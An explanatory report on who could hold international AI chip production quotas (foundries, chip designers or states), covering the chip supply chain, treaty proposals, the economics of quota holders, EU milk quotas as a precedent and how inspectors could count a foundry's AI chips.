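# Who should hold AI chip quotas: foundries, chip designers or states

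## What would an AI chip quota limit, and who could hold one?

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them, so people who want governments to be able to slow AI development often focus on controlling the chips. One idea is a production cap, an international limit on how many AI chips the world makes each year. Somebody would have to divide the cap into quotas, each held by a company or government that must stay within its quota and is accountable if it doesn't. The holders could be the foundries that make the chips, the companies that design them, or states.

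Supporters of a cap want it for different reasons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry about "breakout", in which a country that had stockpiled chips, or the capacity to make them, could leave an agreement and build a dangerous system before anyone could stop it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mainly want to slow the growth of computing power so that regulators have time to put safety evaluations and other controls in place.

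A production cap fixes the total output of AI chips, whoever buys them. Export controls restrict who can buy. The United States already limits which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips, but a manufacturer that loses one buyer under those rules may sell the same chip to another. A limit on use, such as a ceiling on the computation in a single training run, would let companies own as many chips as they liked.

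The cap also needs a unit. A plain count of chips would count a small chip the same as a large one, so chip designers would pack more computing power into each. The US export rules contain a measure that avoids this, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. A cap in TPP would count a chip with twice the H100's speed as two H100s, but it would ignore differences in memory, which matter a good deal for running models. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest defining "high-performance" chips by computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests. Scher and colleagues leave the definition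 of an AI chip to an annex that negotiators would write.

### From design to data centre

An Nvidia GPU of the kind used in AI data centres begins as a design, which Nvidia's engineers in the United States and elsewhere spend years preparing with specialised software. Nvidia doesn't own a plant that could make the chip, so it sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for nearly all leading AI chips.

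TSMC prints the circuits onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can build. Each wafer holds many copies of the design, and TSMC cuts it into separate chips, or dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Today's AI chips are made with processes called "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre", which are labels for a generation of technology more than measurements of anything on the chip. Scher and colleagues estimated that probably two or three plants ran TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which made most AI chips when they wrote. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced manufacturing of this sort, according to Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI hardware.

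The logic die does the arithmetic, and nearly all leading AI chips keep it supplied with data using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The stacks then go to a packaging plant. In its advanced packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC sets the logic die and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. After testing, the finished package is what is usually called an AI chip.

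Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks with networking and cooling equipment. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are among the largest, with plants in several countries, including Mexico and the United States. Cloud and AI companies then install the racks in their data centres.

| Step | Main companies | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
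| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China | United States; China |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC; Samsung and Intel far behind; SMIC in China | Taiwan; South Korea and United States; China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, and the countries where the plants stand |
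| Installation | Cloud and AI companies | The country of the data centre, most often the United States |

An annual cap would have to specify the stage at which a chip counts, because production takes months. Epoch AI estimates that a foundry makes the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. A die that TSMC makes in November would therefore count toward that year's cap if chips are counted when the die is made, but toward the next year's if they are counted when they ship.

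No government has authority over the whole chain, but US authority reaches further than the table suggests, because US export rules can also bind foreign companies. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), but a new round of US controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. Taiwan has jurisdiction over the most important plants, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it could not easily sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still admits international nuclear inspectors, under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They think a similar arrangement could cover chips.

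### Why the designer is rarely the maker

Chip companies once both designed and manufactured their chips. An advanced plant now costs tens of billions of dollars and needs new equipment every few years, so only a company that makes chips in enormous volumes can afford one. A foundry reaches that volume by combining the orders of many designers, and a designer that uses a foundry can enter the business without building a plant. TSMC, which began in 1987 as a manufacturer for other companies, also attracted customers because it did not sell chips that competed with theirs. AMD split off its own plants in 2009. Because of this separation, a quota on the designer differs from a quota on the manufacturer, which would not be the case if Nvidia made its own chips.

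Samsung and Intel both design chips and run foundries, so an agreement might cover either company as a foundry, a designer or both. Samsung also makes HBM. Intel makes many of its own processors but had TSMC make its Gaudi 3 accelerator. TSMC accounts for about 90 per cent of advanced production, so neither company makes much difference to the totals at present, but they are the obvious alternatives for a designer if TSMC had no quota left to sell.

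In-house accelerators, which a cloud or AI company designs mainly for its own data centres, complicate quotas for chip designers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the largest families, and Microsoft and Meta have their own. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to outside customers, but Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves, so there may be no sale or price for an inspector to check. They also tend to work through design-service firms such as Broadcom and Marvell, which turn another company's design into something a foundry can manufacture. These firms often place the order too, so the customer in the foundry's order book is not always the company whose data centres will use the chips.

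China is building its own AI chip supply chain, with Huawei as the leading designer and SMIC as the leading foundry. Scher and colleagues stress how narrow the supply chain is in general, but they count China's as an exception because it already produces some notable AI chips.

### How much of each input AI chips consume

A cap on AI chips would affect some stages of production much more than others, because some serve AI almost exclusively and others do not. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90 per cent of its HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the remaining advanced logic goes into smartphones, personal computers and networking equipment.

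Nobody publishes these shares, so Epoch AI calculated each one from a supply figure and a demand figure. For logic, it divided TSMC's reported revenue from each process generation by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled the result up to include TSMC's competitors, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For HBM, it started from Micron's public statements about the size of the market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI used trade analysts' estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and interpolated linearly between them. It also shifted every supply figure back in time to allow for the weeks between making a component and shipping a chip. After this adjustment, the HBM market came to about $31.6 billion and packaging to about 600,000 wafers.

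On the demand side, Epoch AI used financial filings and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips each company had sold, then added the stocks of parts and unsold chips that Nvidia and AMD hold. It converted chips into components using figures for the size of each die, the number of dies per wafer, the yield and the memory per chip. Many of these inputs are guesses within a range, so Epoch AI ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reported the median.

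The percentages are approximate. Companies report revenue by division, not by chip, so the unit numbers are inferred from assumed prices. Epoch AI left out the stocks that Google and Amazon hold, which probably makes their shares slightly too low. The 12 per cent also covers only four companies and omits the chips of Microsoft, Meta and every Chinese designer. Epoch AI's quarterly breakdown of the same data puts the four companies' share of logic at about 11 per cent and shows their share of packaging falling to 80–85 per cent as TSMC added capacity. None of these problems is nearly large enough to close the gap between 12 and 90 per cent, so the main finding holds.

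A quota on AI chips would therefore cover far fewer wafers than a quota on all advanced chips. AI chips' 12 per cent share of Epoch AI's wafer total is about 400,000 wafers a year. If one in a hundred of the other advanced wafers switched to AI dies, the output of AI dies would rise by around 7 per cent. Those extra dies would be of little use without memory and packaging, where producers have much less room to switch supply unnoticed because AI chips already take nearly all of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also made up about two-thirds of the four designers' spending on components by the end of 2025.

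These proportions will change. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to the 3-nanometre process and AI takes a larger share of capacity. Packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM has been the scarcest since then, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. If an agreement set quotas on the stage with the tightest supply when it was signed, the bottleneck might have moved by the time the quotas took effect.

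### The proposals that include a cap

Few proposals would cap chip production, despite the general interest in controlling chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six of the eight would track chip production, but only two would cap it, the draft by Scher and colleagues and the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. The comparison includes only proposals with substantial detail on verification or enforcement and excludes any that put forward a single policy, so it would have left out a standalone plan for chip quotas. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, bears on whether an agreement could limit several stages at once, but it is not among the eight.

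Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote their proposal as a full treaty text. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans AI training above a set amount of computation and moves all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. Under Article VI, which covers chip production, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of new chips from fabrication through memory, testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. Where monitoring is not feasible, production would stop. The article's last paragraph would let the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". Such limits should allow for the replacement of ageing chips and modest growth in approved uses.

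The cap is thus optional, held in reserve in a treaty that relies mainly on other measures, which may explain why Article VI and the notes on it do not name a quota holder. Their wording offers some support for giving quotas to either states or production facilities. Most of the article's duties fall on states ("No Party sells or transfers"), and elsewhere in the draft Scher and colleagues cite laws by which the United States imposed treaty commitments on chemical weapons and ozone-damaging substances on its own companies. That pattern would suit national quotas. But the monitoring applies to production facilities, and a council that can have an unmonitored plant stop work could presumably also set a quota for a monitored one. The article hardly mentions chip designers, and nothing in it suggests quotas for them.

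Al Ramiah and colleagues describe in more detail how quotas would be divided. "Countries or blocs", such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would allocate quotas to "domestic manufacturers". An international agreement or an alliance of chip-producing countries would coordinate the national figures. This is a state quota with sub-allocation, in which each government receives a share and divides it among its firms. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a threshold, and one that exceeded its quota could be fined or lose its licence or its access to vital inputs.

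It is unclear which firms are meant, because "manufacturer" and "chipmaker" could refer to TSMC or to Nvidia, whose chips carry its own name although TSMC makes them. The verification plan suggests foundries, since chipmakers would log every batch of wafers and inspectors would compare the log with the factory's output. The penalties fit both readings, because they include the loss of lithography machines, which would hurt a foundry, and the loss of design software, which would hurt a designer. If "domestic manufacturers" are foundries, Taiwan would have most of the world's output to divide and the United States rather little, and if they are designers, the reverse would be true.

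Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two existing systems as models for their quotas, and each has a different kind of holder. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs and gives them to individual companies. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, sets production targets for its member states. These precedents therefore do not settle whether companies or states should hold AI chip quotas either.

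No production cap on AI chips is in force anywhere, and in late 2026 one between the United States and China looks distant. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown of AI development, saying America must stay ahead of China, and the executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Later that month the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue does not yet cover chip production. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, AI chips and export controls remained in dispute (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes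 linger*). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say new American curbs on AI chips have since put the truce under more strain.

### Three designs

Treaties bind states, and companies comply only because a government makes them, so even a quota in TSMC's name would need a government to enforce it. The three kinds of quota differ in whose share the agreement fixes and who can then divide that share further. An Nvidia GPU with an American design, a Taiwanese logic die and Korean memory would count against a different quota under each.

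Under a foundry quota, each company that manufactures AI chips could make only a set amount of them per year across all its customers. GPUs and Google TPUs made by TSMC would count against TSMC's quota, while Huawei chips made by SMIC would count against SMIC's. Phone and laptop chips would be exempt, so the agreement would need a way to distinguish AI chips from a foundry's other output. TSMC would decide which customers' orders to fill within its quota, adding to its already considerable power over them. A variant would count chips when they leave advanced packaging rather than the wafer plant, but TSMC would still be the main quota holder as long as it dominates both steps.

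Under a designer quota, each company that designs AI chips may have only a set amount of them made each year, at any foundry it chooses. An Nvidia GPU would count against Nvidia's quota. Nvidia could move orders from TSMC to Samsung or Intel, but this would not get it more chips, and the foundries would be free to expand or compete for business. Google and Amazon would also hold quotas, which would in effect limit the growth of their own data centres. The agreement would have to settle who the designer is when Broadcom places the order for a chip that Google conceived, and it would need a rule for companies that want to design their first chip.

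Under a state quota, each government holds a national share and divides it among sub-holders at home by licence, auction or some other method. The agreement first needs a rule for which state a chip counts against. A GPU designed in the United States and made by TSMC in Taiwan might count against either of them, or against the country whose data centre will house it. The choice of rule would shift most of the world's output from one national account to another. Each government could also choose its own kind of sub-holder. Washington might divide its share among Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon while Beijing gave all of its share to a few plants, and either could change the division the following year without asking the other.

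## In theory, when does it matter who holds the quota?

If foundries compete with one another and chip designers do too, a binding limit on AI chips leads to the same output and final price whichever of them it applies to. This follows from the economics of taxation. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), writing about a carbon tax, treat it as a basic principle that neither the burden of a tax nor its effect on efficiency depends on which company pays it to the government. For example, a tax on refineries raises the price of petrol by as much as an equal tax on petrol stations. The principle also applies to quotas, because a cap works like a tax whose rate adjusts until demand fits the limit. The choice of quota holder changes only who receives the scarcity rent, the extra profit that arises because a cap holds output below demand.

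### A worked example

Suppose demand for AI chips follows the formula P = 70 − 3Q, where P is the price of a chip in thousands of dollars and Q is the number sold in a year, in millions. Making a chip costs the foundry $15,000, and designing and supporting it costs the designer $10,000. These figures are hypothetical. Without a cap, competition pushes the price down to the combined cost of $25,000, and buyers take 15 million chips a year, since 70 − 3 × 15 = 25.

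Now an agreement caps output at 10 million chips a year. Buyers bid the price up to 70 − 3 × 10 = 40, or $40,000. A chip still costs $25,000 to design and make, so somebody gains $15,000 on each one, or $150 billion a year.

If foundries hold the quota, designers have to compete for 10 million places on the production lines. A designer that can sell a chip for $40,000 and has other costs of $10,000 will pay a foundry up to $30,000 to make it. Competition between designers pushes the price up to that level, so the foundries receive the whole rent. If designers hold the quota, the foundries can make more chips than designers are allowed to order. The foundries compete for those orders, which keeps the price of manufacturing at $15,000, and the designers keep the rent. If a state holds the quota and auctions permits, companies bid up to $15,000 for each permit and the treasury collects the $150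 billion in rent.

| Per chip, in thousands of dollars | No cap | Foundries hold quota | Designers hold quota | State auctions quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the buyer | 25 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Foundry receives | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Designer keeps after paying the foundry and for any permit | 10 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| State receives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Chips sold (millions) | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

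A state could also give its permits away. Buyers would still pay $40,000, because a company that can sell a permit for $15,000 won't use it on a chip that earns less. But the rent would go to the companies that received the permits. Metcalf and Weisbach object to free permits for carbon emitters because the value goes to the companies' owners, and they think a government could find better uses for the money, such as lowering income or payroll taxes.

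Chip buyers lose the same amount whoever holds the quota. They pay $150 billion more for the 10 million chips they get, and they lose another $37.5 billion by going without 5 million chips that they value at more than the production cost. So if all the assumptions held, negotiators who cared only about the number of chips could choose the holder on other grounds, but several of the assumptions are doubtful for AI chips.

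### Companies large enough to move the price

In the example, no company is big enough to affect the price by itself. Suppose instead that one company designs every AI chip, while foundries still compete. Each extra chip it sells lowers the price of all the others, so its revenue from one more chip is 70 − 6Q thousand dollars, which is less than the price. It stops expanding sales when this revenue falls to the cost of $25,000, at 7.5 million chips and a price of $47,500. A cap of 10 million chips would then have no effect, whoever held the quota.

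Output falls further if this designer also has to buy from a single foundry, because each company adds its own margin. The designer will pay the foundry at most 60 − 6Q per chip, which is its revenue from one more chip minus its own cost of 10. This is the foundry's demand curve, so the foundry's revenue from one more chip is 60 − 12Q. The foundry therefore makes 3.75 million chips, where that revenue equals its cost of 15, and the designer sells them for $58,750 each. This assumes that the foundry sets a price and the designer then decides how much to order. If the two companies negotiated price and quantity together, they would do better to make 7.5 million chips and earn about $169 billion between them, instead of $127 billion, though they would still have to agree on how to split it.

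Market power alone doesn't make the choice of holder important. Mansur (2012), in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*, analyses such a chain of two monopolists and shows that a charge per unit has the same effect on output whichever of them pays it. With a charge of t per chip, output in the example satisfies 70 − 12Q − 25 = t in either case. Mansur calls this the "irrelevance result", a name taken from an earlier paper by Chiu, Mansley and Morgan about where in the supply chain to fight the drug trade.

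Market power determines whether a cap binds. In the example, two designers of equal size that each choose their output while taking the other's as fixed would make 10 million chips in total, exactly the cap, so it would not reduce their output. Five such designers would make 12.5 million, and the cap would bind. Physical shortages can also keep a cap from binding. While high-bandwidth memory is scarce, a cap that allows more chips than the memory supply can support would have no effect.

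A quota can also protect a large company from its rivals, in which case who holds it affects output. Suppose designers compete, and the agreement gives one foundry 9 million of the 10 million chips and the other foundries 1 million. The others can't expand, so the large foundry can raise the price by leaving some of its quota unused. It earns most by making 7 million chips, which brings the world total to 8 million at $46,000 each. If designers held the same 10 million, they could take their orders elsewhere whenever the large foundry limited production, as long as other foundries had the plants. Samsung and Intel could not replace TSMC quickly, so giving designers the quotas would restore competition slowly, if at all. Unused quota matters little if the agreement is meant only to cap production, but it leaves buyers with fewer chips at a higher price.

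### What the quota counts, and what counting costs

Metcalf and Weisbach conclude that, since the stage at which a tax is collected doesn't affect the outcome, a government should tax wherever monitoring is cheapest. When they wrote, the United States had about 146 oil refineries and 247 million registered motor vehicles, so it should tax the carbon in petrol at the refinery.

This works because a litre of petrol releases the same amount of carbon whoever burns it. Mansur describes a case where emissions depend less closely on the fuel. Twenty years earlier, US regulators had limited the sulphur dioxide that power plants emitted, and many plants responded by installing scrubbers, which remove the gas from the smoke. A limit on the sulphur in coal would have encouraged plants to buy cleaner coal but given them no reason to install scrubbers. To choose which stage to regulate, Mansur therefore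 adds up three costs: the extra expense of complying when a rule at that stage misses cheaper methods, the number of companies to monitor multiplied by the cost of monitoring each one, and the damage from production that the rule doesn't cover.

The computing power from a wafer can vary more than the carbon in a litre of petrol. If a foundry's quota counted wafers, a designer that got 20 per cent more computing power out of each wafer would increase the world's supply without anybody exceeding a quota. The increase would count against a designer's quota set in total processing performance (TPP). Foundry and designer quotas are equivalent only if they use the same unit, and a foundry may find it easier to count wafers than to measure the performance of its customers' designs.

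The number of companies is also a less useful guide for AI chips than for petrol, because only a handful of companies matter at either stage. Coal is a closer comparison, since the United States had 1,438 coal mines in 2006 and 1,470 coal-fired generating units, so the number to monitor hardly favoured either. Metcalf and Weisbach chose the mines because mines also release methane, and one taxpayer could then pay for both gases. Mansur assumes for simplicity that every company costs the same to monitor, whether it supplies fuel or burns it. That assumption is questionable for AI chips, because an inspector in a wafer plant would see quite different things from an auditor of a designer's orders.

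### When quotas don't move freely

Some companies will start with less quota than they could profitably use and others with more, but this need not matter if they can trade. Hahn and Stavins (2009), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocation on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, start from the Coase theorem. Under this theorem, if bargaining costs nothing and some other conditions hold, the party causing a harm and the party suffering it will reach the same efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal rights. The corresponding claim for a permit market, which Hahn and Stavins call the independence property, is that permits end up with the same companies whoever receives them first. When this property holds, a government can hand out permits in the way it considers fair and leave efficiency to the market.

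The initial distribution of permits affects the final one when a large company can influence their price. *Market power and transferable property rights* (Hahn 1982, a working paper published in a journal in 1984) models one dominant company among many small ones. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) explain that the final distribution in this model is never completely independent of the initial one.

In a simple example, one large designer and many small ones share a cap of 10 million chips. The large designer's profit on its next chip, before it pays for any quota, starts at $27,000 and falls by $2,000 with every million chips it makes. For the small designers together, it starts at $23,000 and falls at the same rate. Total profit is highest when the large designer makes 6 million chips and the small ones make 4 million, because the next chip is then worth $15,000 to either side. If the large designer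 starts with a quota of 6 million, nobody has a reason to trade. If it starts with 2 million, it buys only about 2.7 million more, because each further purchase would raise the price of all the quota it is buying. If it starts with all 10 million, it sells only about 2.7 million, to keep the price of quota high, and makes about 7.3 million chips itself.

The world gets 10 million chips in each case, so the cap holds and only the division among designers changes. That is a fairly mild failure for an agreement about AI risk, though Nvidia's starting share would matter a great deal to its competitors.

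Politics could restrict trade in quota more than prices do. A government is unlikely to let its companies sell quota to companies in a rival country. If it blocks these sales, each country keeps the share it was first given.

Who holds the quota can also matter when prices are fixed. Metcalf and Weisbach note that where regulators control electricity prices, it may matter which companies receive free permits, because a company that can't raise its price can't collect the rent. A foundry that had promised to make chips at $15,000 for the next three years would be in the same position. Even if it held the quota, its customers would keep the rent until the contracts ran out.

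### Production outside the agreement

A cap raises the price of chips, and a higher price attracts producers who aren't bound by the cap. Economists call this leakage. Suppose that producers outside the agreement add 200,000 chips a year for every $1,000 by which the price exceeds $25,000, while the members keep to their cap of 10 million. The price then settles at about $34,400, outsiders make about 1.9 million chips, and world output is about 11.9 million. The members' rent falls from $15,000 a chip to about $9,400.

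Other things being equal, Mansur advises regulating the stage where outside supply responds least to price. For AI chips that is probably manufacturing, because an advanced foundry is much harder to start than a design company. Quotas for designers would leak badly if a company in a non-member country could design a chip and have TSMC make it. The members could prevent this by forbidding their foundries to accept orders from designers without a quota, but the foundries would then do much of the enforcement.

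Leakage also happens between products. Mansur points out that a narrowly defined good usually has close substitutes, so a narrow rule may leak more than a broad one. If the rule defined AI chips narrowly, buyers would switch to chips just outside the definition.

Mansur distinguishes leakage from "reshuffling", in which companies make the same goods as before but change who is recorded as buying them. If a state requires its electricity retailers to buy clean power, generators can assign their clean power to that state and their dirty power to its neighbours without changing what they generate. National chip quotas would be open to something similar, since a company with offices in several countries might be able to choose which country's quota a chip counted against.

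### Milk quotas at the farm or the dairy

The European Community came close to testing the equivalence when it limited milk production in 1984. High support prices had led farmers to produce far more milk than people would buy, and governments were paying to store and dispose of the surplus butter and milk powder. Each member state received a national total and had to divide it using one of two formulas, which the Council of the European Communities defined in *Council Regulation (EEC) No 856/84* (1984). Under Formula A, each farm had its own quota and paid a levy on any milk above it. Under Formula B, each dairy had a quota for the milk it bought and paid the levy on any excess, then recovered the money from the farmers who had increased their deliveries.

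*Council Regulation (EEC) No 857/84* (1984) set the levy at 75 per cent of the target price for milk under Formula A and 100 per cent under Formula B, "in order to obtain equivalence of results". The rates differed because a dairy adds its farmers' deliveries together. Suppose two farms have quotas of 100 tonnes each, and one delivers 110 tonnes and the other 90. Under Formula A, the first farm owes the levy on 10 tonnes. Under Formula B, nobody owes anything, because the dairy has bought exactly its 200 tonnes.

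Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Northern Ireland chose Formula A, and the rest of the Community chose Formula B, according to the European Commission's *Milk: The Quota System* (1984). Greece had so many small buyers of milk that the Community treated them as one, which made the whole country a single pool. Michael Jopling, the British agriculture minister, told Parliament that because England and Wales had chosen Formula B, some farmers could exceed their quotas without penalty as long as others fell short (Hansard, 1984). Farmers under Formula A had no such protection. Another minister explained in Hansard that levies could be due even in a year when the country as a whole was below its quota.

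Formula B's higher rate did not make up for the effect of pooling quotas within each dairy. A farmer who went over quota under Formula A was certain to owe 75 per cent of the target price on the extra milk. Under Formula B he would owe at most 100 per cent, and only if the whole dairy went over. If he thought the chance of that was less than three in four, he could expect to owe less under Formula B. Nott and Doyle (1988), in *Milk Quotas in the European Community*, found that more countries had chosen Formula B than officials apparently expected, and that pooling within dairies had made total production higher than expected. The Community responded by cutting quotas further. It also let the Netherlands switch to Formula B to gain the same flexibility, but refused to let Germany do so.

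By 1987 the ministers had decided that Formula B "has not proved a sufficient deterrent" to the farmers who exceeded their quotas by the most. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 773/87* (1987) made Formula B much more like Formula A. It required dairies to share out unused quota in proportion to each farm's quota, so that the largest over-producer could no longer use most of it. It also allowed states to charge the full levy to any farmer at least 10 per cent or 20,000 kilograms over quota, even when the dairy was within its limit.

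*Council Regulation (EEC) No 3950/92* (1992) merged the two formulas. It set a single levy of 115 per cent of the target price, on the grounds that different rates made no sense once farmers everywhere were in a comparable position. Farmers owed the levy, but dairies were liable for collecting it and paying it over because they seemed best placed to do so. States could still choose to pool unused quota within each dairy, across the country or not at all.

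Whatever the formula, the quotas held production down. Deliveries were 0.4 per cent below the Community's total quota in the first year, then 0.9 and 0.8 per cent above it in the next two. Nott and Doyle put production in 1988 at about 90 per cent of its 1983 level. The European Court of Auditors concluded in its *Special Report No 14/2009* (2009) that the quotas had effectively limited production but had been too high for a long time. The European Milk Board (2009), a dairy farmers' association, took this as support for keeping controls on volume. None of these figures separates Formula A from Formula B, and states chose their own formula, so the milk quotas can't show how large the difference between the two was.

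The equivalence holds only if the cost of exceeding the limit reaches whoever decides to produce more. It broke down with milk quotas because a dairy with many suppliers passed on only part of that cost, and a foundry with many customers could do the same. Suppose two designers each have a quota of 5 million chips, and one wants to order 6 million and the other 4 million. If they can't trade, the world gets 9 million chips. If a foundry holds the whole 10 million quota and serves both, the world gets 10 million. Pooling makes fuller use of a cap, which suits chip buyers, but makes any one designer less accountable for growth. With milk, a farmer could decide to pay the penalty and exceed the limit. Pooling should cause less trouble with AI chips if the limit is a fixed ceiling with a severe penalty, as it presumably would be.

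The rent did not always stay with the legal holder either. In England and Wales the Milk Marketing Board, which bought farmers' milk, held the quota, but each farmer had a share that he could sell along with a piece of land. In the year to March 1987 about 5 per cent of the quota changed hands, and by early 1988 the right to produce a litre of milk every year cost 2 to 2.5 times the price of a litre. France forbade such trade, and quota there had no market price. The rules for dividing a quota further can therefore matter more to who profits than the choice of legal holder.

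### Permits for AI companies instead

Some proposals would move the limit further down the chain, to the companies that train AI models. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article by Joel Christoph for the World Economic Forum, proposes a scheme in which a regulator caps the total computation available for high-stakes training runs and auctions permits that AI developers can trade. A developer with strong safeguards needs fewer permits than one with weak safeguards for the same amount of computation. Random audits and rising penalties enforce the limit, and the auction revenue could pay for auditors in countries that have none.

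Mansur's scrubber example is the best argument for this design. A developer can make a training run safer without using fewer chips. A chip quota gives it no incentive to do so, but permits weighted by risk do, if evaluators can measure the risk well enough to set the weights. However, a regulator has to decide which runs count as high-stakes, and Christoph concedes that developers might split their work into pieces small enough to escape the cap.

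The equivalence between stages also fails for chips because they last for years, unlike petrol or milk, which people use once. Under training permits, the stock of chips could keep growing, and with it the risk of breakout, even if every company obeyed the rules. A production cap slows that growth.

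## How would quotas on foundries work, and what could inspectors check?

A quota on foundries works only if somebody can count the AI chips that a plant makes, and existing proposals give little detail on how to do this. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, three include inspections of chip plants, but neither of the two with a production cap does. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have inspectors check factories' batch logs, which narrows the gap slightly.

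Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, come closest to describing what a foundry quota would need. They suggest that inspectors could check whether a plant stays under a maximum number of chips, or whether it makes only authorised designs. A foundry quota would need both checks, because a plant could get around a limit on AI chips if it decided which designs counted as AI chips.

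### A year under a foundry quota

Before the year began, each foundry would declare its advanced plants, how many wafers each could process a month, and the designs it expected to make. It would mark every design as AI or non-AI and state the TPP of the AI designs. The list of plants would be short. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20.

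The foundry would log each batch of wafers and its chip design as the batch entered the production line. Inspectors could count the wafers at that point, the working dies after testing, or the finished chips after packaging. Weeks or months separate these stages. Epoch AI assumes that testing and cutting a finished wafer take one to four weeks, and that packaging and final tests take about eight more. The inspectors would check the foundry's running total against their own observations and camera footage, then deduct it from the quota.

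A foundry such as TSMC would have to stop putting new AI wafers into production well before it reached its quota, because wafers already on the line would go on turning into chips for months. It would also have to estimate how many of the dies would work. The agreement would need a rule for cases where more dies worked than expected. The foundry might have to destroy the extra ones, or keep them under seal and count them against next year's quota.

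If a quota cut TSMC's output of AI chips, the plant would keep running, because TSMC could offer the freed capacity to phone and computer companies. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that TSMC would fall short of demand for its 3-nanometre process for two years, and that these companies would be among those going without. Selling them the capacity would make a quota cheaper to obey, but AI wafers and other wafers would then share the same machines all year, so an inspector would have to tell them apart.

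### Telling AI dies from phone and computer chips

The size of this problem depends partly on the share of a plant's output that goes to AI. The available estimates are far apart, but they differ in scope and date. Epoch AI estimated that AI accounted for about 12 per cent of advanced logic dies in 2025. In the model that Chiam and colleagues use, AI takes just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027.

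| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) |
| Wafers in the total | All 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, worldwide | TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers |
| Chips counted as AI | Accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | All accelerators, plus the processors and networking chips that work beside them |
| AI share | About 12 per cent | 86 per cent |

A good part of the gap comes from which wafers are counted in the total. Epoch AI estimates that 3-nanometre wafers made up about 37 per cent of the advanced wafers that foundries produced in 2025. If AI chips used 86 per cent of the 3-nanometre wafers and none of the 5-nanometre wafers, they would account for 32 per cent of all advanced wafers. Most of the remaining difference comes from growth in demand and the wider definition of an AI chip.

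Inspectors would find it easier to monitor a plant that makes mostly AI chips. If AI chips use 12 per cent of wafers, which is Epoch AI's figure, secretly switching one in a hundred of the other wafers to AI dies would raise AI output by about 7 per cent. If AI chips use 86 per cent, the same switch would add less than 0.2 per cent, and switching every remaining wafer would add only 16 per cent.

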